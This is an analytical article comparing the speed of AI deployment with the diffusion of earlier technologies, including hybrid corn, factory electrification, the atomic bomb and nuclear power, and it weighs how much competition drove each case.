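# The speed of AI deployment compared with earlier technologies, and the part played by competition

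## The claim, and how the speed of a technology is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from its inventors to the people, firms and countries that use it. Economists have measured it since the 1950s, at first for seed and farm machines and later for railways, telephones and computers, and they have usually found that it takes years or decades. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, a common argument in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) has been that AI is breaking this pattern and that the break is dangerous. The argument runs four claims together:

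1. Earlier transformative technologies came into use slowly, over decades.
2. AI is coming into use much faster, over months or a few years.
3. Competition between companies, and between states, causes the difference.
4. Institutions cannot keep up: rules, expertise and plans arrive long after wide use, a delay known as institutional lag.

How fast a technology spreads, why it spreads at that speed, and whether regulators cope are separate questions, and evidence about one often doesn't answer the next. Evidence that ChatGPT spread faster than the telephone, for example, would not explain why it did or show whether regulators coped.

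*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, says that earlier revolutions "unfolded over decades", whereas "AI capabilities are advancing at unprecedented speed". Grey and Segerie see AI development as a race, in which each party gains by being first and so has a reason to hurry. In what is usually called a race to the bottom, one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, its rivals match the cut, and all of them end up less safe than they would prefer while holding roughly the same relative positions.

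The comparison is loose because the older revolutions took place in factories, farms and homes, while the unprecedented speed refers to improvement in what AI systems can do. Capability and use can change independently, since a model can improve every few months without being used, or spread to millions of people without improving. In the passage, competition also makes companies hurry, and the short timeline in turn "intensifies competitive pressures". If that is right, finding speed and competition together does not show which caused the other.

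Grey and Segerie also give a counterexample to the simplest form of the competition claim. Drug companies compete hard and gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to approval rules, liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough early on about a technology's effects to steer it well, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that it is hard to change. This problem exists at any speed, but faster diffusion would presumably make it worse by shortening the time in which people can see the effects and still act on them.

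### What "fast" can refer to

Most people in this argument use the word "deployment", which covers events that can be decades apart. Invention is the making of a first working version. Release is when a developer makes the technology available to users outside its own organisation. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or country to use it, and diffusion, strictly, is the spread of adoption through a population or an economy. Intensity of use is how much adopters use it, for example the share of their working hours they spend with it. Economists who compare countries also use the term "adoption lag" for the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country.

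The videocassette recorder was invented in 1952 but did not take off until the late 1970s, according to Synthesis' *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011). The internet spread quickly by one measure and slowly by another. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, puts the internet's average adoption lag at six years, against 51 for the telephone. But developing economies that have the internet use it only about 44 percent as intensively as advanced economies do.

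Popular comparisons often mix different measures. WIPO, for example, compares the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month. This sets spread across countries against a number of users. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) also gives a closer comparison, reporting that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Even so, the telegraph reached a country only after wires had been strung and offices staffed, whereas ChatGPT is counted as reaching a country once one person there opened a website.

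### The logistic curve

Within a single population, adoption tends to follow an S. A few people start, then many follow in a short period, then the last holdouts come in slowly. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

$$Y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *Y(t)* is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time *t*. *K* is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt, which may be well below 100 percent. The midpoint *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The speed parameter *b* sets how steep the curve is. Each year, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who eventually will but have not yet grows by a factor of *e* to the power *b*, which is about 2.7 when *b* = 1.

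Diffusion researchers often summarise speed as the time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. Setting *Y* equal to a fraction *p* of *K* and solving for *t* gives

$$t_p = t_0 + \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For *p* = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, about 2.197, and for *p* = 0.1 it is the same number with a minus sign. Subtracting one date from the other leaves

$$t_{90} - t_{10} = \frac{2\ln 9}{b} \approx \frac{4.39}{b}$$

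The result does not depend on the ceiling or the midpoint. A technology can therefore spread fast even if it starts late or stops at a low level, and a single number for its speed will not show either.

The classic case is hybrid corn, a cross-bred seed that American farmers began planting commercially on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, fitted S-curves to its spread district by district. Suppose hybrids cover 10 percent of the corn land in a district with a speed of 1.00 and a ceiling of 100 percent. Over the next five years the share rises to 23, 45, 69, 86 and 94 percent. The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4 years, compared with 8.8 years at a speed of 0.5. (Griliches used a narrower window, from 12 to 88 percent, which gives four and eight years.) Starting dates also differed, with parts of Iowa reaching 10 percent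 in 1936 and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the ceiling was between 30 and 60 percent.

The pace of adoption depended mostly on profit. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre from switching, and they switched faster. When adoption began depended on supply, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the biggest markets. Griliches could explain much of the variation without reference to rivalry between farmers.

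The claim about competition is hard to test because rivalry and other causes can produce the same S-curve, so the curve's shape doesn't show why a technology spread quickly. Fink and colleagues list several theories that could explain the shape. In one, adoption spreads like an epidemic as people learn from earlier users. In another, differences between firms, such as size and workers' skills, make adoption worthwhile for some before others. In a third, firms have a strategic reason to adopt early, and in a fourth, the gains from adopting shrink as more competitors do so.

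The curve also leaves out how much each adopter uses the technology. An Iowa farmer who sowed one small field with hybrid seed counts the same as one who sowed the whole farm, and almost no farmer switched completely on the first trial. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow a logistic path when the measurement includes intensity of use. One reason is that the share of households with electricity cannot pass 100 percent, but the electricity each household consumes can keep rising as long as people find new uses for it.

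### Two centuries of adoption lags

The main source for comparisons across countries and centuries is a series of papers by the economist Diego Comin and several co-authors. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. In the fuller working draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found an average of 47 years and a median of 35, because a few very long lags raised the average.

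Comin and Hobijn inferred the year each technology reached each country from the bend in its usage curve, rather than looking the year up. Their model predicts that use of a technology (measured in steamship tonnage, kilowatt-hours or telephones, for example) grows quickly just after arrival, as new versions come in, and then more slowly. The equation represents this with a term in ln(*t* − *T*), where *T* is the arrival year. The slope of that term is 1/(*t* − *T*), which falls from one-fifth after five years to one-fiftieth after fifty. If one country's curve is still bending sharply when another's is nearly straight, the first country must have started later. Comin and Hobijn correct for income, and they don't use the height of the curve to date arrival because height reflects how intensively a country uses the technology. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives arrival dates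 of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

Of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, 836 gave usable estimates. Most of the rest failed because the model estimated that the technology arrived more than ten years before it was invented. The usable lags describe the typical path of a technology's use, not the date it was first used. For example, American trains had carried passengers since 1830, but the estimated American lag for passenger railways is 57 years, which implies arrival in 1882, though the model fits passenger railways worse than almost any other technology in the sample.

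The next table sets the averages and American figures in the 2008 draft beside the averages in the 2026 WIPO paper, all in years.

| Technology | Invention | Average lag (2008 draft) | US lag (2008 draft) | Average lag (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 35 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
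| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The "decades" in the popular argument are mostly averages across countries, which overstate the delay in the leading country. The telephone took two years to reach the United States and half a century to reach the average country in the sample. Setting ChatGPT's first months among Americans against a world average of 45 years therefore compares a leading country with an average one. The American figures are also limited, because a technology can arrive in a country long before people in its factories learn how to use it.

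Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars. They estimate an average lag of 41 years, based on 1,275 usable pairs of technology and country out of 2,233. They report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000. The decline is clear, but the 15-year figure is doubtful because it does not match their estimates for individual technologies. Only two of the technologies date from after 2000, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and their lags are seven and two years. The figure is closer to the average for all thirteen technologies from 1950 onwards, which is between 16 and 17 years.

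In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they started using a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they used it.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was shrinking long before generative AI. In the 2008 draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and the rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn note that this cannot go on forever. If the trend is extended from the internet's eight-year lag in 1983, the lag reaches zero around 2002. On that trend, it is not very surprising that a technology from 2022 appeared everywhere almost at once. Anyone who credits competition with AI's speed therefore has to explain what competition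 added to a decline that was already two centuries old. Faster price declines are another possible explanation. Synthesis quotes an estimate that prices of electricity and motor vehicles took about seven decades to fall tenfold, while computer prices took 35 years. WIPO attributes ChatGPT's reach to digital infrastructure that was already in place.

Not every technology has sped up. The silicon solar cell dates from 1954, and its average lag of 56 years is longer than electricity's. Genetically modified crops still take about 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO. After its release, modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States and five years in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approvals were simpler.

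Fink and colleagues find that lags shortened faster after 1990, by 5.7 percent for each later year of invention, compared with 0.9 percent before. But that result depends on three generations of mobile network, and the underlying data measure how many people are within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The lags are also measured from different starting points. For solar cells and electric cars, the starting point is a laboratory device or a prototype, while for the mobile networks it is commercial launch, which leaves out the years of development. WIPO's comparison also leaves out those years for generative AI by counting from ChatGPT's release. If the count starts in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design on which ChatGPT runs, the lag is about five years, the same as the American figure for the internet.

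## Electric power in American factories

Electricity had reached the United States by about 1902 on Comin and Hobijn's estimates, but American factories got little extra output from it until the 1920s. Thomas Edison's company began selling current from a central station in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first drove machinery with electricity the next year. By late 1886, 250 motors designed by Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, were running in American cities. Adoption therefore began soon after release, but it took decades for motors to drive most factory machinery and so make factories more productive.

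*An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a 1982 research report by Devine, gives the horsepower of the engines and motors that drove factory machinery. The table shows each source's share. Steam turbines and internal combustion engines make up the rest.

| Year | Total (million horsepower) | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
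| 1889 | 5.8 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 9.9 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 16% | 1% |
| 1939 | 52.1 | 86% | 8% | 1% |

The electric share of factory power was already about 11 percent in 1904, so its rise from 10 to 90 percent took more than 35 years, compared with 4.4 years in the hybrid corn example. The later figures probably overstate how much of the work motors did, because they measure rated capacity, and a factory with a motor on every machine needed far more capacity to do the same work.

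### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-driven factory, a single engine usually drove all the machines. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from floor to floor through holes in the ceilings. More belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and each countershaft to a machine. To start the machine, the operator pulled a lever that moved the belt from an idling pulley to a working one.

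The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites estimates that turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

At first, manufacturers changed only the power source that turned a factory's shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Electricity was attractive there because a wire could carry cheap water power from a dam upriver. Small workshops, unlike most large mills, could save money by buying current from a central station, because a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one burned as little as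 1.5 pounds.

In the 1890s some manufacturers replaced the long shafts with short ones, each with its own motor and its own group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning just under a mile of shafting in about 40 shops. With this "group drive", a manager could stop one group while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped only one group. Shops could also face any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with one long shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving cut the total by less than 1 percent.

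The bigger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and no overhead shafts were needed. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Cranes could travel through space that belts had filled. Factories became lighter and cleaner, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so the average factory probably gained less, but even a small part of that gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

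Unit drive also cost more to install. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor needed to meet only the group's average load plus a margin, because the machines rarely all peaked at once. The motors for unit drive therefore often had, together, five to seven times the capacity of the single motor they replaced. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used each system. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

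### The productivity gains of the 1920s

Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, rose by about half in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Such a broad acceleration suggests a cause common to many industries.

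*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made electrification the standard example of a technology whose productivity gains were delayed, and later writers have extended the comparison to AI. David was responding to a remark the economist Robert Solow made in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David suggested that the gains might not have had time to appear. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates the argument that a general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy) delivers its full gains only after complementary investment in new buildings, equipment, skills and ways of organising work. These changes typically take decades. David found that the productivity surge of 1919 to 1929 was strongly associated with the spread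 of unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor.

Some of the delay follows from arithmetic. Suppose a new method needs a fraction *s* less input per unit of output than the old one, and factories use it for a share *p* of their output. The average input per unit is then 1 − *sp*, and productivity is 1/(1 − *sp*). If *p* follows a logistic curve with a speed of *b* and a ceiling of 100 percent, productivity grows at the rate

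$$g = \frac{s\,b\,p(1-p)}{1-sp}$$

This rate is highest when

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-s}}{s}$$

which is always more than one-half. For a saving of 25 percent, the peak comes when factories make 54 percent of output the new way. David makes the same general point, that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after the halfway mark. Electric motors passed half of factory capacity shortly before 1920. The formula takes the speed of diffusion as given, though, so it cannot explain why the halfway mark took almost forty years to reach.

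### What caused the delay

Devine and David give several reasons why electric power spread slowly through factories. Neither measured what effect more competition would have had, so we have to infer it for each cause from how that cause slowed adoption.

David and Wright attribute the slow spread of electric power mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old mill makes a yard of cloth for 9 cents in wages, materials and fuel, and its owner paid for the building and engine long ago. A new electric mill could make it for 7 cents, but would also have to earn 3 cents a yard to repay its construction. The owner would be worse off rebuilding, and a competitor who built the new mill would need to charge 10 cents, so the old mill could stay in business. More competition would not have changed this calculation much. Growth did more to spread electric power, because a firm that needed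 a new factory anyway could design it around motors, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. Some older plants kept their line shafts, turned by electric motors, until the 1960s.

But old equipment does not fully explain the slow switch to electric power. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly, almost as much as the 4.1 million they added in electric motors. Some of those engines probably went into extensions of existing shaft systems, but many manufacturers were still choosing steam for new capacity more than twenty years after Edison's first station opened.

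The price of electricity is one likely reason. By David's figures, the real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, the 1920 price was about a fifth of the 1902 price. Steam turbines made large power stations cheaper to build and run, and alternating current let them serve customers over long distances. The share of manufacturers' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36 percent in 1909 to 57 percent in 1919.

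More competition between power companies might well have slowed the electrification of factories. Large stations needed large markets, which utility executives such as Samuel Insull in Chicago created by merging small companies. Devine dates state-regulated territorial monopolies to 1907, and David and Wright credit political changes that freed utilities from most regulation by individual towns. In this case new institutions helped the technology spread. Britain, which had many small supply companies, was late to build large regional networks.

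However, utilities had to compete with factories' own generators, so they had a reason to make switching easier. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge. Price was only part of the problem, since energy was a small share of production costs. For small firms, getting electricity without building a power plant may have mattered more than a slightly lower bill.

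Manufacturers also had to redesign their buildings, machines and working methods together. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary, which made them less useful until factories began to use more specialised machines. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build machines that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their product lines, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend.

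Toolmakers had little reason to redesign their machines before customers wanted motors, and customers had less reason to buy motors before suitable machines were available. More competition between toolmakers might have brought those machines sooner, but it would not have removed this problem. The moving assembly line, which worked better with electric wiring than with drive shafts, spread quickly in the 1920s partly because Henry Ford deliberately explained its engineering to others. It would have spread more slowly if rival manufacturers had guarded their methods more closely.

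Finally, few people knew how to use the motors well. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was still trying to persuade other engineers that electricity could distribute power inside a factory as well as bring power to it. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric wrote that it was difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. Competition seems most likely to have helped here, because companies that wanted to sell equipment had to teach their customers. When a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids in 1893, Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske proposed large motors to turn the line shafts. General Electric proposed seventeen smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines, and won with the most expensive bid. More sellers might have spread such ideas faster, though they would have competed for the same few engineers.

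### Later revisions to the story

The main revision came from David and Wright, who argue that electrification alone cannot explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and tried to keep workers longer. High schools were also producing more graduates who could learn new routines quickly. These changes had mostly separate origins, but they made electrified factories more productive. If David and Wright are right, some of the productivity gain depended on labour-market changes that could have come earlier or later, so the four decades between Edison's station and the surge were not simply the time electricity needed to mature.

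Another possible cause is better management. Devine's 1982 report cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who wrote that large companies run by salaried managers matured in the same years. Electric drive and better management probably reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

British factories adopted electric power faster than American ones had, which shows that the American delay was not inherent in the technology. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright argue that Britain caught up because, as a follower, it could adopt a developed system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. However, faster adoption did not bring larger productivity gains. Output relative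 to labour and capital together grew by 1.9 percent a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5 percent a year in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

The economist Jack Triplett made a different objection in 1998, arguing that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the timing of one revolution is a poor guide to the other. David replied with an estimate that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, close to electricity's 7.0 percent a year from 1899 to 1948. But at a comparably early stage, from 1892 to 1902, electricity prices fell by only 1.3 percent a year, which supports Triplett on prices alone. David's stronger reply is that the pace depended on how easily firms could change the rest of production. He also warned against using the electric motor's adoption curve to predict the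 computer's, because future private and public decisions would shape how computers spread.

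## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

American factories took almost forty years to get half their power from electric motors, but the atomic bomb was used on a city six years and eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. For most of those six years and eight months, the scientists and officials who built the bomb believed they were racing Germany. Two decades later, competition for sales between two American companies helped nuclear power stations spread faster than natural gas, wind or solar power did at a comparable stage.

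### The race for the bomb

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find barium in uranium they have bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain that uranium atoms have split. |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, calculate that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 could make a bomb (an underestimate). |
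| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves a much larger American effort. |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project. |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first controlled chain reaction. |
| November 1944 | Allied investigators find that Germany has no bomb. |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders. |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in New Mexico. |
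| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima. |

Many of the physicists who worried most about a German bomb were refugees from Europe, such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. Germans had discovered fission. Other reasons for alarm, according to HistoryNet, were that Germany had started uranium research before the United States and had quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors, after an Allied attack. Many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes a similar belief among American officials that lasted until 1944.

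This fear changed how the Americans worked. Groves built plants for several methods of making bomb fuel at the same time, because nobody knew which would succeed and finding out first would have taken time. The Chicago reactor ran at half a watt on its first day. Twenty-one months later, the DuPont company started a reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, designed for 250 million watts. It stopped within hours because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing neutrons. DuPont fixed this by loading more fuel, which was possible only because its engineers had included about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. The whole bomb project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

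Germany was hardly racing to build a bomb by late 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by then that an attempt would probably fail, and they never organised an industrial programme like the American one. The Allies learned this from the Alsos Mission, a team that followed their armies through Europe looking for German scientists and papers. In November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

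The Americans carried on at full speed. They were still at war with Japan, and military planners had discussed Japanese targets as early as May 1943. Officials had also secretly spent a huge sum that they would have to justify to Congress, and some expected the bomb to strengthen the United States in its dealings with the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but his colleagues stayed.

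Fear of a rival explains why the project started and why it was so hurried, but not its last nine months. The race also sped up only one side. German leaders would have gained as much from a bomb as the Americans, but they put their resources elsewhere because they didn't expect to get one in time to affect the war.

### Early plans for international control

Some scientists tried to plan for the consequences before anyone had used the bomb. In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists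 who advised the government, including the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and officials kept to their plan to bomb Japan.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department, addressed the limits of inspection. The same mines and factories can supply either power stations or bombs, so an inspector who finds one learns little about what its owner intends. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb fuel. Countries would keep only safer activities, such as research with small reactors. A government that opened its own mine or seized an international plant would immediately reveal its intentions, and other countries would have perhaps a year to respond.

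In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. Ten of the twelve countries on the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

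Institutional lag doesn't explain the Baruch Plan's failure very well, because Baruch presented the plan only ten months after Hiroshima, when one country had the bomb and none had a nuclear power station. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and many historians doubt he would have accepted any plan that the American Congress would also accept. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

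### The missile gap

The Americans misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have up to ten prototype missiles ready by mid-1959. By August 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

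In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental ballistic missiles, fewer than American analysts had estimated. The analysts had little evidence of what Soviet factories were producing, so they based their estimates on what the factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the error worse by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American spy satellites had begun returning photographs that August, and by September 1961 intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States already had several dozen ICBMs. Kennedy's administration still went ahead with a large expansion, which eventually produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As with the German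 bomb, the work continued after better information had removed the original reason for hurrying. The American expansion helped prompt a Soviet buildup, and the Soviet Union passed the American number of ICBMs around 1970.

### General Electric, Westinghouse and the turnkey plants

Civil nuclear power began under government control. A 1946 law gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a monopoly on reactor fuel. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors licensed by the AEC, which was also trying to promote them. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes how the AEC paid for many kinds of experimental reactors and then for demonstration plants. In 1957 Congress capped the damages a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident. The two main manufacturers, General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse, had told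 Congress they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without such protection.

By 1962 nuclear power worked, but electricity from coal was cheaper, so most electricity companies saw no reason to take the risk. Westinghouse then sold two large reactors, with some government support, in December 1962 and January 1963, while GE had not had a reactor order since 1961.

GE responded by bidding for a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. *Containing the Atom*, Samuel Walker's (1992) history of nuclear regulation, describes a bidding war for the contract, which *Time* magazine called "almost a must" for GE. The company won in 1963 by offering a 515-megawatt plant for a fixed $66 million. GE would design and build the plant and obtain the licences, so in theory the customer would only have to turn a key. The utility calculated that this "turnkey" plant would produce cheaper electricity than coal.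 GE expected to lose money but hoped to open up the market.

Westinghouse copied the offer. Coal suppliers cut their prices to keep customers, so the two companies had to compete with coal as well as with each other. Counts of the turnkey plants range from 12 to 14, depending on which contracts are included. GE stopped offering turnkey plants in June 1966, and Westinghouse soon did the same. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, cite an estimate that the two companies together lost about $1 billion, though they treat the detailed figures as educated guesses.

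The campaign to sell reactors succeeded. Utilities ordered 7 in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, by Montgomery and Quirk's count. Most of the later contracts had no fixed price, so the utilities now bore the risk of cost overruns. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that nuclear power took 12 years from its first commercial plant, in 1957, to add a gigawatt of capacity in a single year, compared with 23 years for natural gas, 26 for wind and 28 for solar.

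The contest between GE and Westinghouse was only part of the reason. Demand for electricity was growing by about 7 percent a year, coal plants were under pressure to reduce air pollution, and groups of utilities were linking their networks, which made very large plants easier to use. Utilities were also regulated monopolies. They could usually pass higher costs on to customers, and regulators allowed them to earn more profit the more they invested. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, calls this arrangement a de facto insurance policy for buying experimental technology, and blames government subsidies for pushing companies towards bigger plants. Montgomery and Quirk think utilities had good reasons to buy nuclear plants even at somewhat higher prices, because the plants protected them against rises in coal and oil prices.

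Explanations of the turnkey prices differ too. In a common account, GE deliberately sold below cost and planned to break even after about three plants, as its engineers learned. Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, suggests that manufacturers accepted early losses to secure profitable fuel contracts. Montgomery and Quirk point out that many of the cost increases, including a steep rise in wages, came after the companies had withdrawn the offer. On their reading, GE and Westinghouse paid for a private demonstration programme without knowing how much it would cost.

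Competition between manufacturers may have sped up the American boom, but a determined government could build reactors at a similar speed without it. France's state-owned utility began a major programme in 1974 and built some fifty reactors in about fifteen years, with one main supplier.

### Orders ahead of experience

To compete with coal, the manufacturers made their reactors bigger, because many costs, such as the site and the control room, do not rise in proportion to a plant's output. Two of the leading early plants, Dresden in Illinois and Yankee in Massachusetts, produced 180 and 140 megawatts. The reactor Westinghouse sold in December 1962 was to produce 550 megawatts, more than twice as much as any reactor then running. Designs soon grew to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts, while operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less.

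Walker calls this "design by extrapolation". Engineers enlarged the components on paper and added wide margins for error, without waiting to see how a medium-sized plant performed. They had designed coal plants this way since the early 1950s, apparently with success, so the method did not seem reckless.

Long construction times made mistakes expensive. Oyster Creek, the first fully private nuclear plant, entered commercial service in December 1969, about six years after the contract. It was more than two years late, partly because of cracked welds in the vessel that held the reactor core, according to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*. Montgomery and Quirk's figures add up to 87 reactor orders from 1963 to 1969, and about 45 utilities had ordered or built a nuclear plant before Oyster Creek was running. An Iowa farmer could try hybrid corn in one field and see the harvest before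 sowing more, but a utility had to commit to an entire plant. About half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they never used what they had learned on a second.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) later compared the estimated costs of 75 plants at the start of construction with their final costs. Gillespie and colleagues reproduce its figures, which are adjusted for inflation.

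| Construction began | Plants | First estimate (dollars per kilowatt) | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 169% |

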